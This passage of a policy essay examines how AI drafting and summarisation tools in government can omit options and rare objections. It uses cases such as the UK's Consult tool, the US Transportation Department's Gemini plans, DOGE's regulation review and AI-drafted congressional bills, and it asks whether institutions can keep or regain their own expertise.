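Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it wouldn't apply to the side-collision rule, which sets a door standard for every new car. A Secretary of Transportation could draw as strongly on an AI draft as the German bank did on credit scores, and no driver could use the SCHUFA judgment to challenge the rule.

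## Whether a body can notice what its papers leave out

A Secretary of Transportation who thinks a draft's door standard is too weak can cross out the number and write a higher one. But if the draft never mentions road junctions, every figure in it may be correct, and she will notice the gap only if she already knows something about junctions. Bachrach and Baratz saw that power could lie in keeping a matter from coming up. An AI system can have the same effect without anybody intending it, since it can leave out an option when it searches for documents, summarises them or suggests its own ideas.

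### The sixth document

Computer scientists use the word *vector* for the list of numbers that a search system makes from each text. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and none of them has an obvious meaning. For simplicity, suppose there are only two, one for how much a text is about cars and one for how much it is about roads. The system compares vectors by the angle between them. For (a, b) and (c, d), the *cosine similarity* is

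(a·c + b·d) ÷ (√(a² + b²) × √(c² + d²))

With positive numbers like these, the result ranges from 0, for texts with nothing in common, to 1, for texts with the same balance of subjects.

Suppose NHTSA's collection holds six relevant documents, and the system passes the best five to the language model. One official asks how strong car doors should be, and that question's vector is (1, 0). Another asks how to prevent injuries in side collisions, and that question's vector is (1, 1).

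| Document | Vector | Score for the question about doors | Score for the question about injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash tests of stronger doors | (9, 1) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Cost of thicker door beams | (8, 2) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| History of the current door standard | (7, 2) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Carmakers' views on the standard | (6, 2) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Injuries by type of car | (5, 2) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
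| Study of fatal crashes at junctions | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The junction study finds that most deaths happen at speeds where a stronger door makes little difference. This is the decisive objection to a new door standard, but the study ranks sixth for the first official, whose memo won't mention it. The second official gets the study but not the crash tests.

Passing six documents instead of five would solve the problem here, but in a collection of 60,000, nobody knows in advance what limit would be enough. The score also measures how closely a document resembles the question, so a serious objection to a proposal can score low because it often comes from a different subject.

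In one unusual case, Spangher and colleagues could count what a real search missed. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it had received about 25 million comments, and it cited individual comments in its replies. An earlier researcher had traced about 1,200 links between replies and comments. Spangher and colleagues' program, which runs a vector search and then checks the most likely matches with other models, found 88% of these links, and some of those it missed were weak. This is a good result, but they could measure it only because the earlier researcher had already listed the links. One of the models that checked matches did well on aviation rules but very badly on NHTSA's, although the test included at most 25 true matches for NHTSA.

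### How common points crowd out rare ones

Suppose 10,000 people comment on the door standard. 6,000 say that cars already cost too much, 3,000 want stronger doors, and 995 complain about the deadline. The other five are road engineers who point out that the deaths happen at junctions. A 200-word summary that gave each point space in proportion to its support would leave out the engineers' point, because its share would be a tenth of a word.

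That would be fair if the Secretary wanted to know what the public thinks, but if she is looking for faults in the rule, one good objection is enough. American courts expect agencies to answer significant comments, including those made by only one person. Such comments are probably common. Spangher and colleagues merged near-identical comments and found that at least half of the provisions that drew any comment drew no more than two.

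*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote their views. Another 4,500 people wrote their opinions and rated summaries, partly on how well the summaries represented those opinions. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores from 0 to 1 how well a summary represents an opinion.

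To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The summaries were less representative of participants who thought their views differed from those of most Americans, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs restart useful conversations about race. The gap for these opinions averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for people chosen at random.

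The bias therefore seems real but modest, and an average doesn't show how many opinions were left out entirely. The scoring model is also imprecise, with a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments. General-purpose chatbots did worse, with a correlation of only about 0.20 for the best of them, so asking one whether a summary had left anyone out would have been a poor check. Giving the summarisers more opinions to read didn't help much either, since their scores rose only until they had about 100.

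*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between debate summaries that misrepresent a speaker's position and those that omit the speaker entirely. A reader who doubts how a summary reports someone's position can check the transcript, but the summary gives her no reason to look for a speaker it leaves out.

### The options a model thinks of

A drafting system can also suggest options without reading anyone's comments. Peter and colleagues found that training makes some policy ideas far rarer in models' answers. In their test of models on proposed federal rules, Spangher and colleagues also counted how many of the public's points each of five models raised by itself. Across 558 rulemakings, the models raised between 27% and 40% of them. GPT-5-mini also had a different idea of what a comment is for:

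| Share of claims | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changing the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue from procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

An agency that used this model to look for objections would learn a lot about how to improve its rule but very little about why it might not want a rule at all. This is partly because the task was about how a proposed rule should change, but an official with a draft on her desk would probably put the question the same way.

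The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because an average rulemaking in the test had about 25 comments containing 78 different claims, and no single analyst would think of all 78 either. When the researchers had models answer as seven different kinds of commenter, the best result rose to 60%, mostly because the models wrote several times as many claims. Models newer than GPT-5, the strongest one tested, might do better.

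The models also produced ideas that the public didn't. Between 55% and 63% of their claims were new points about topics that people had raised, and another 8% to 17% were about topics that nobody had mentioned. Spangher and colleagues didn't judge whether these ideas were any good. If even a few were, a drafting system could add options to the Secretary's list that her staff and the public had missed. She can't tell from the length of the list whether that has happened, since a list of ten ways to strengthen a door can still leave out the junctions. As Ji observes, people can have the illusion of a real choice even when they have plenty of options.

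### Consult

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse the responses. Consult suggests a list of themes from the available responses to each question, and the officials in charge of the policy can edit the list. A language model then labels each response with the themes it contains, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

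Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on a consultation about health and disability benefits. Reviewers saw one response at a time, with Consult's themes already ticked, and corrected the ticks if necessary. In the main part of the test, they left the ticks unchanged on 73% of 70,738 responses.

The evaluation measured agreement with an *F1 score*. Let P be the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and R the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found. Then

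F1 = 2·P·R ÷ (P + R)

If Consult identifies one theme correctly and misses another, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67. Consult's average score was 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same responses, their average agreement was only 0.710. The evaluation concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process at this task.

But reviewers who all start from Consult's ticks will tend to agree with those ticks more than with each other. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's score against Consult is 0.8, but their score against each other is 0.67. Consult would get the higher score even though both reviewers thought it had missed something. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would give Consult a perfect 1. These reviewers evidently did read, since they spent longer on longer responses, but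 their median time was 19 seconds. The test would have been fairer if some reviewers had started with empty boxes.

The reviewers could see when Consult had overlooked a listed theme, because they had the whole response in front of them. They added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. They would have found it much harder to spot a theme missing from the list. They could report one only by ticking "None of the above", which they did for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200. That is reasonable evidence that the list contained all the common themes, but weak evidence about rare ones, because those 3,200 responses could contain one neglected argument or hundreds. Reviewers might also have left the box unticked when a response made a new point alongside a familiar one.

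The evaluation then checked whether Consult's mistakes changed the ranking of the most common themes, and found that themes moved half a place on average. The check excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. If a question received 40,000 responses, a theme could appear in 1,999 of them and still be excluded.

Two other results affect how much to trust the scores. On responses sent through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers in a first round of checks, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In a second round it scored about 0.86. The evaluation includes no explanation for the increase, which could reflect a better list of themes or less demanding reviewers. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, in which Consult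 scored 0.76 and the median review took 23 seconds.

Officials who do this work by hand also omit things, and in one respect their method is worse. They usually draw up the list of themes from a sample of responses, then sort the rest. If one response in 1,000 makes a particular point and officials read 300 at random, the chance that none of those 300 makes it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Consult starts with every response it has, although it may fold a rare point into a broader theme.

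### LLaMandement

French ministers face a similar volume of paper when parliament debates a bill. Members can propose thousands of amendments, and officials prepare a note on each one for the minister to use in the chamber. The note begins with a short, neutral summary of the amendment. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that the finance ministry adapted to write these summaries. It was trained on 15,397 amendments from 2023, paired with summaries by officials, so it learned what officials usually leave out as well as what they include.

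Leaving things out takes judgment. One amendment that Gesnouin and colleagues reproduce would raise the tax-free allowance for people who cycle or share a car to work from €800 to €1,000 a year and create an extra duty on tobacco. A good summary would probably omit the tobacco duty, because French legislators routinely add one to satisfy a constitutional rule against proposals that reduce revenue. A reader who didn't know this might think a new tax had been hidden.

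Ten experienced tax drafters rated summaries of 30 amendments without knowing whether the model or officials had written them. The model's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20 and the officials' averaged 16.5. The model's scores also varied more, which suggests that it wrote more of the very poor summaries. An average amendment is only about two pages long, so an expert could easily have noticed a missing provision. But the drafters gave each summary a single mark for overall quality, so the published scores don't separate points lost for omissions from points lost for clumsy wording.

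The ministry also tested the model for political bias, but it did so by counting hurtful language in replies to English prompts about subjects such as communism and right-wing populism. The test didn't measure whether the model summarised left-wing and right-wing amendments equally fully, which would matter more to a minister.

LLaMandement's omissions are still less dangerous than Consult's because it summarises one amendment at a time. If it leaves out an important clause, the amendment remains on parliament's list and its sponsor can explain the clause. A person whose argument is lost in one of Consult's broader themes has no such opportunity.

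### Checking a summary of thousands of comments

An official can check a two-page amendment in minutes. A summary of 10,000 comments is harder to check, as Ascher points out, because the only sure way to find out what it omits may be to read the comments, the work the summary was supposed to save. Ascher therefore thinks agencies may have to avoid using AI for this task if they can't find a practical way to verify the result.

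Sampling works well for common points. If 5% of the comments make a point, an official who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. But only five of the 10,000 comments on the door standard came from the road engineers. If she reads 200 comments, she has about a 10% chance of finding any of those five. To reach 95%, she would have to read about 4,500.

Ascher suggests two tests that take less work. An agency could have AI summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with the analysis its staff made at the time. It could also pick out significant comments independently and check whether the summary covers them. The first test can reveal an omission only if the staff's analysis included the missing point. For the second, the agency must first find the significant comments. It could start by reading every comment from organisations, but Spangher and colleagues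 classed nearly one in ten comments from private individuals as technical, so the agency could easily miss one from, say, a retired road engineer.

Human summaries of comments are no easier to check. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of comments to any reply from an agency. When they counted groups of near-identical comments instead, the figure ranged from about 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. Agencies don't have to answer every comment, and staff may have read many they didn't answer. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials considered and dismissed a point or never noticed it. AI summaries should be compared with this record rather than with a perfect reading of every comment.

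### When a second summary reveals the gap

A language model may give a different answer each time, so Ascher recommends asking it the same question more than once. Differences between the answers reveal uncertainty, and agreement gives more confidence in the result. Repeating the question won't reveal an omission if every summary leaves out the same thing.

Suppose any one summary has a 70% chance of leaving out the engineers' point. If each summary misses it independently, the chance that all of them do falls quickly as their number grows. Now suppose instead that the summaries share a search, which fails to find the engineers' comments half the time. When the search does find them, each summary still has a 40% chance of leaving the point out. One summary is exactly as bad as before, but extra ones help much less:

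| Number of summaries | Chance that all miss the point, independent | Chance that all miss the point, shared search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |

However many summaries the official orders, the second figure never falls below 50%.

Two independent summaries can even give her an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one summary lists 20 points, another lists 15, and 12 appear in both. The first summary found 12 of the second's 15 points, or 80%, which suggests that its 20 points are about 80% of the total. That makes

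20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

points in all. Together the two summaries list 23, so about two are probably still missing.

The estimate fails if both summaries favour the same points. If all 15 points in the second also appeared in the first, the formula would give a total of 20, and the official would conclude that nothing was missing. Two summaries of the same five documents could easily produce this result, even if different companies' models wrote them. Points that many sources make tend to appear in both summaries, which makes the estimate too low even when the summaries come from separate searches.

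She would do better to start one summary from the question about doors and another from the question about injuries, since in the earlier example the two searches together found all six documents. She could also ask for the titles of documents that were narrowly left out, which fits Niu's suggestion that organisations track what a system omits as well as what it shows. A title such as "Fatal crashes at junctions" might be enough to make her look. But if the collection contains nothing about roads, she will have to ask someone who works on them.

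## What has happened where governments already draft with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write its rules with Google's Gemini. Officials with questions about subjects such as road junctions need knowledgeable colleagues to ask, and the department had been losing staff. By then it had nearly 4,000 fewer employees than the 57,000 it had when President Trump returned to office a year earlier, and more than 100 of those who left were lawyers.

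### Twenty minutes for a draft rule

In December 2025 more than 100 employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration of drafting rules with Gemini. The presenter asked the audience for a topic that might need a rule and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a proposed rule. One attendee remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Another remembered him calling most of the preamble, which explains the rule, "word salad".

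One employee noticed that the document seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The 80–90% may therefore be a share of the pages rather than of the decisions. A side-collision rule might have a 200-page preamble and a single line stating how strong the door must be. The preamble still matters because it is where the agency has to discuss the alternatives it rejected.

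At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a rule should go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough".

If reviewers and the agency use the 21 days they ordinarily get for comments and replies, nine days remain to gather evidence, choose between options, get two committees to approve the project and write the text. Gemini would shorten only the writing. The target would put most pressure on the stage when somebody might have thought of the junctions.

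One employee took the presenter to mean that staff would in future "proofread this machine product". Justin Ubert, an official at the department's transit agency, told an AI conference that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Ascher concludes from such remarks that language models are set to make the decisions. That goes further than the evidence, which is a sales pitch, a target and a prediction. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

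Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, was also sceptical, comparing the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Two months before the demonstration, officials acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) that they lacked some of the technical capabilities they needed to use AI on a large scale.

### The rules that followed

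By January the department had used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on it. The rule was unpublished and ProPublica didn't identify it, so outsiders can't compare the AI draft with the officials' version.

The department has since worked on some important rules. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June 2026 proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the department withdrew part of its civil rights rules the same month. We don't know whether Gemini helped draft either document.

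The civil rights rule shows that an agency can save far more time by skipping public comment than by drafting with AI. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Simon (2026), members of Congress objected that the department was preparing to finalize the change without inviting public comment. Skipping the usual 60-day comment period also excludes the people most likely to warn of problems.

The department's best-documented use of AI in rulemaking is more modest. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes software that sorts public comments and detects whether their tone is favourable. In July, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy that promises a public inventory of AI uses and more oversight for those with a larger impact. An inventory can show that a drafting tool exists, but not necessarily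 which parts of which rules it drafted. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, lawyers who deal with environmental agencies told Rodriguez (2025) that it was hard to learn how and when agencies were using AI.

### What a court can check

American courts expect *reasoned decision-making*. An agency must look at the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts led to its choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Its highway safety agency, NHTSA, cancelled the requirement in 1981 because carmakers were planning to use belts in nearly every car and drivers could detach them. The Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it hadn't considered requiring airbags,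 the obvious response if the belts didn't work.

Here a court caught an omission, which deciding bodies find hard to do. But the judges added that an agency needn't consider every conceivable alternative. NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing standard already mentioned them. A court probably wouldn't fault the agency for leaving out junction redesign, which has never been part of a door standard, since NHTSA has no power over roads. The law is most useful for catching omitted options that are close to the existing rule, which a specialist might also have spotted.

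A drafting system could also make this duty easy to satisfy. NHTSA lost in 1983 because it had said nothing about requiring airbags alone. Today an official could generate paragraphs rejecting all the obvious alternatives within a minute. Judges would then have to decide whether the reasons were good, and they usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

Courts are also reluctant to ask whether officials did their own reasoning. In a 1936 case about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court said that judges shouldn't question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. Courts therefore normally treat a Secretary's signature as the Secretary's own judgment, without checking whether the person with formal authority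 also had real authority.

There is an exception for reasons that are plainly invented. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because internal records showed that the Secretary had wanted the question before his staff looked for a justification. An agency head who types in a weak door standard and asks for arguments does much the same. If the agency keeps her prompts, they could become evidence against her.

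Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, ask whether agencies that rely on AI can meet these duties at all, and warn that greater efficiency may mean less transparency. Hans van Oostrom, an AI specialist quoted by Bloomberg, said people generally can't tell how current systems reach their conclusions. That is a serious problem if the agency's only reason for a number is that the system produced it, but it matters less if an engineer can defend the number from the crash data, since nobody can directly observe how the engineer thinks either. The legal risk therefore gives agencies a reason to keep the engineer.

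### Keep, delete or partly delete

In February 2025 an executive order told agencies to review all their regulations with help from DOGE, the cost-cutting team, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* recounts. In a presentation dated July 1, which the *Washington Post* obtained, DOGE proposed using an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. It estimated that about 100,000 could be eliminated by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes the *Post*'s description of the method: "mostly through the automated tool with some staff feedback".

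The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was given a gentler description of the tool. According to documents seen by FedScoop, it would recommend that officials "keep, delete, or partial delete" each rule. Lawyers would then review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE assured them they would be in control "every step of the way".

They would have had the last word, but none of the three possible recommendations was to strengthen a rule. A reviewer could have kept, trimmed or abolished an outdated door standard, but would have had to go outside the process to improve it. The people who designed the process, not the AI, left that option out, in pursuit of the president's policy. This is therefore better evidence that power passes to those who instruct the system than that nobody holds it.

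The reviewers' control also depended on how many of them there were. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* repeats the presentation's claim that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or at least 108 each working day. One lawyer checking them all would have had about four and a half minutes for each section, and ten lawyers sharing the work would have had about 45 minutes. The number of lawyers isn't known, but the tool reportedly misread the law, so they needed enough time to catch its errors.

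The extent of its use is uncertain. Three HUD employees told the *Post* that the department had used it recently. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the unrestricted use of AI in regulation, later wrote that it was unclear whether DOGE's SweetREX tool, which DOGE had pitched to HUD, was ever deployed. The presentation counted decisions rather than repeals, which normally also require public notice and comment.

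*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that the Treasury has reported a tool, like DOGE's, that can pick out rules for removal and draft the documents. Choosing which rules come up for repeal is a direct form of agenda setting, because even an official who reads every draft carefully will read only about the rules the tool selected.

### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

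In Congress, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026 Politico reported, after interviews with eight current and former officials, that aides and outside groups were sending the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. The central claim in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, The Next Web's summary of that report, comes from one unnamed person who had advised the office on AI. This person said that the office's lawyers spend more time fixing such bills than they would need to write them from scratch.

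Nobody has published measurements to confirm that. Warren Burke, who heads the office, had been more cautious in his testimony for a House hearing in March, writing that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". Part of the problem predates chatbots, since, as he also wrote, text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review whether a person or a computer produced it.

Wade Ballou, Burke's predecessor, said that AI misses the difference between a tax credit and a tax deduction. For someone who pays tax at 22%, a $1,000 deduction is worth $220, while a $1,000 credit is worth the full amount. Another bill might define "state" as the 50 states and so exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. Drafting errors like these determine who gets the money. A lawyer can return the choice to the member by ringing the office to ask which was intended, but a lawyer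 who is too busy to ring has to guess.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about consequences and alternatives before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s the tax committee began to demand finished text at the outset, so AI has sped up a change that was already under way. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* adds that aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. If so, they will be less able to answer legislative counsel's questions.

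Reports about the flood of AI bills often cite a 72% rise in requests to the office. The figure comes from Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, and covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Burke didn't attribute it to AI, which he mentioned only as something his office was studying. His testimony of March 2026 gives totals for the first 13 months, so we can work out what happened in between:

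| Requests to the office | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |

After the early rush, requests ran slightly below their previous level, even as chatbots improved and became more popular. Each request could still take longer, though, and the lawyers who handle them are newer to the job. By the March testimony, the office had 78 lawyers, 59% more than in the Congress of 2019–20, but their average experience had fallen by 22%, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years.

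In 2025 the office introduced a "formatting only" service for clients who already have a text and don't want legal review. This was a sensible way to save time for harder work, but it also means that a member can introduce a bill written by a chatbot without any of the office's lawyers examining its substance. It is unclear how often this happens, partly because people who use AI for this tend not to talk about it, as one aide told Politico. Politico reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written.

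In June 2026 an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Without those words, probably nobody would have asked about AI. Luna said that most staff use AI, that she hadn't used it for the amendment itself, and that she had told her staff to double-check.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral summaries of bills, has been stricter. It tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Some of the tests must have used models that are now badly out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best systems could do by the end of 2026.

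Its director, Karen Donfried, then suggested that an AI tool could identify which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts summarise those first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. This is a much easier task than summarising bills, and anyone can check the answer against the House's schedule. But it would give AI a role in deciding which bills get summarised.

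### Ministers and councillors elsewhere

Outside the United States, announcements are easier to find than records of use. The United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and expected to legislate 70% faster. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) describes a paper that Irish ministers received in November 2026 as a call to improve public services and waiting times. Neither is evidence that AI already prepares the papers a cabinet uses to make decisions.

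Besides building Consult, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024 for work such as drafting and summarising. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial did not examine what ministers then decided.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* revealed how Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had used ChatGPT, after obtaining his records through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question matters more here, because the causes a minister accepts partly determine which remedies they will accept. His department said that the chatbot didn't replace advice from officials. It isn't clear from the records whether any policy changed as a result.

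Such habits should be compared with how people actually make policy without AI, not with an ideal. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who used to lead data science in Downing Street, recalls policies that "four blokes from the same school" made there overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. In her experience, policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws. A drafting system could have supplied some of those questions, but this would have helped only if one of the four had been willing to consider them.

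Another of her examples is less encouraging. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed much of the probation service to private companies and paid them by results that it couldn't properly measure. Probation staff objected, but the ministry went ahead without a pilot. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. The ministry already knew about the objection, so a more complete briefing wouldn't have helped.

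The clearest case of a deciding body approving an AI draft comes from Brazil. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for a law to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He told the Associated Press that he submitted the result unchanged and didn't tell his colleagues where it came from. The 36-member council passed it unanimously. He revealed its origin only after it had become law, and said it would never have reached a vote if he had revealed it earlier.

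Rosário chose the bill's aim, AI wrote its terms, and the other councillors reviewed it as they would any other bill. It would be an overstatement to say they lost control, because the bill was short and popular and they could read all of it before voting. But their votes show that a legislature can pass a competent AI draft without anyone treating it as AI-written, which is the opposite of what happened to the bills in Washington.

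### Why better drafts may get less attention

Lawyers in Washington rework AI-drafted bills because the bills are bad, but their complaints are an unreliable measure of who is in control. Suppose an office receives 100 AI-drafted bills, and one in ten leaves out an option the sponsor would have preferred. With a poor system, 40 of the bills contain obvious errors. Lawyers rewrite those from the beginning and find any missing options as they go. They read the other 60 quickly and miss the six omissions in them.

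Now suppose a better system makes obvious errors in only five bills, so the lawyers complain an eighth as often. The other 95 bills now get the quick read, and if one in ten still omits something, nine or ten omissions go uncorrected. The improved system therefore has more influence over what Congress considers.

The result reverses if the better system also omits options less often. If it omitted an option from one bill in 20, fewer than five omissions would survive, and the sponsors would be better off than before. The two systems do equally well when the better one omits an option from about 6% of its bills. Nobody has counted such omissions in real bills or rules, so we can't say whether any current system is above or below that rate.

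The House lawyers evidently still read what they receive, which is some evidence that institutions keep control, but they may be reading closely only because they have to. Porto Alegre could be a sign of lost control, but the council might have passed the same law if Rosário had written it himself. To know whether AI drafting made a difference, we would need to compare similar decisions that officials made with and without AI drafts, and none of these governments has published such a comparison.

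Within about a year, the Transportation Department came under a president who wanted fewer rules, lost more than 100 lawyers and planned to draft rules with Gemini. Even if the department published every prompt, it would be particularly hard to work out which of the three had changed a rule.

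## Whether a body can keep, or win back, the ability to prepare its own choices

If an institution can quickly relearn how to prepare its own choices, handing that work to AI is a fairly safe experiment. The Transportation Department could hire new lawyers, but none of them would know why it rejected a stronger door standard ten years ago. Governments haven't drafted with AI long enough to show whether they can regain the ability, so the best evidence comes from legislatures that lost expertise for other reasons and from doctors who worked with AI and then without it.

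### Congress without its technology office

In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that Congress had to take much of the executive's scientific advice on faith. "We are not the rubber stamps of the administrative branch of Government," he said. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* says OTA produced about 750 reports and papers. Critics said its work was slow, sometimes biased, and duplicated what others did, and in 1995 Congress stopped funding it.

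Other offices shrank too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. The Congressional Research Service lost more than 27%, and the House science committee nearly 45%. Research by George Yin, which TaxProf Blog summarises, found that staff numbers fell especially sharply at the House committee that writes tax law.

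The Brennan Center argues that after the cuts, members of Congress relied more on outsiders, including lobbyists. Its main example is the "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors on the border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, but it didn't work properly. Signs of trouble appeared by 2007, but Congress apparently accepted an assurance from Boeing, the builder, that the technology was proven. The Office of Technology Assessment might have caught the problem, but one failed project can't show that it would have, and Congress had also relied on outside experts before the cuts.

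Congress could have reopened OTA just by funding it, because it never repealed the law that set the office up. Several attempts failed, including one in 2019, when the House voted $6 million for the office but the final budget left the money out. Congress instead built up the GAO, whose new technology office opened that year with 49 staff and had 157 by August 2023. Rebuilding took about four years, but Congress had taken 24 years to agree to do it on that scale. AI could lengthen such delays, since a legislature that gets passable memos from a drafting system has less reason to pay for analysts.

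Filling posts also doesn't restore experience, as the recent hiring at the House's bill-drafting office shows.

### What happened when experienced legislators had to leave

In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long legislators could serve. These limits are a useful comparison because they removed experienced legislators without changing the legislature's formal authority. For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found that governors and agencies gained influence over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs lost it.

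Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, looked for the same shift in California's budgets. In 1990 the state's voters limited members to six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. The same measure cut spending on staff, and nonpartisan experts bore most of the cuts. Cain and Kousser compared governors' proposals with the final budgets, line by line, in three areas. They chose two pairs of years with similar politics and finances. The table shows the legislature's changes as a share of final spending:

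| | Democratic governor, 1980–81 (before limits) | Democratic governor, 2000–01 (after) | Republican governor, 1987–88 (before) | Republican governor, 1997–98 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

Overall, the legislature changed about half as much of the budget as before, and Cain and Kousser suggest that term limits may bring an era of executive dominance. But the whole decline came from health care. Members changed slightly more of the higher education budget than before and much more of the small budget for business services. Newcomers may have lost control mainly over the programmes hardest to learn, although four budgets are too few to be sure. Kousser found similar declines in Colorado, Maine and Oregon,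 while legislatures without term limits in Illinois and New Mexico grew stronger.

California's legislature regained some of its lost oversight. It had ordered about 45 audits of state agencies a year in the 1980s. The number fell to about 34 in the years after the vote and recovered to about 43 once a new generation had learned to use them, though the audits covered fewer departments. But requests for information attached to the budget fell from 199 a year to 119 and stayed there.

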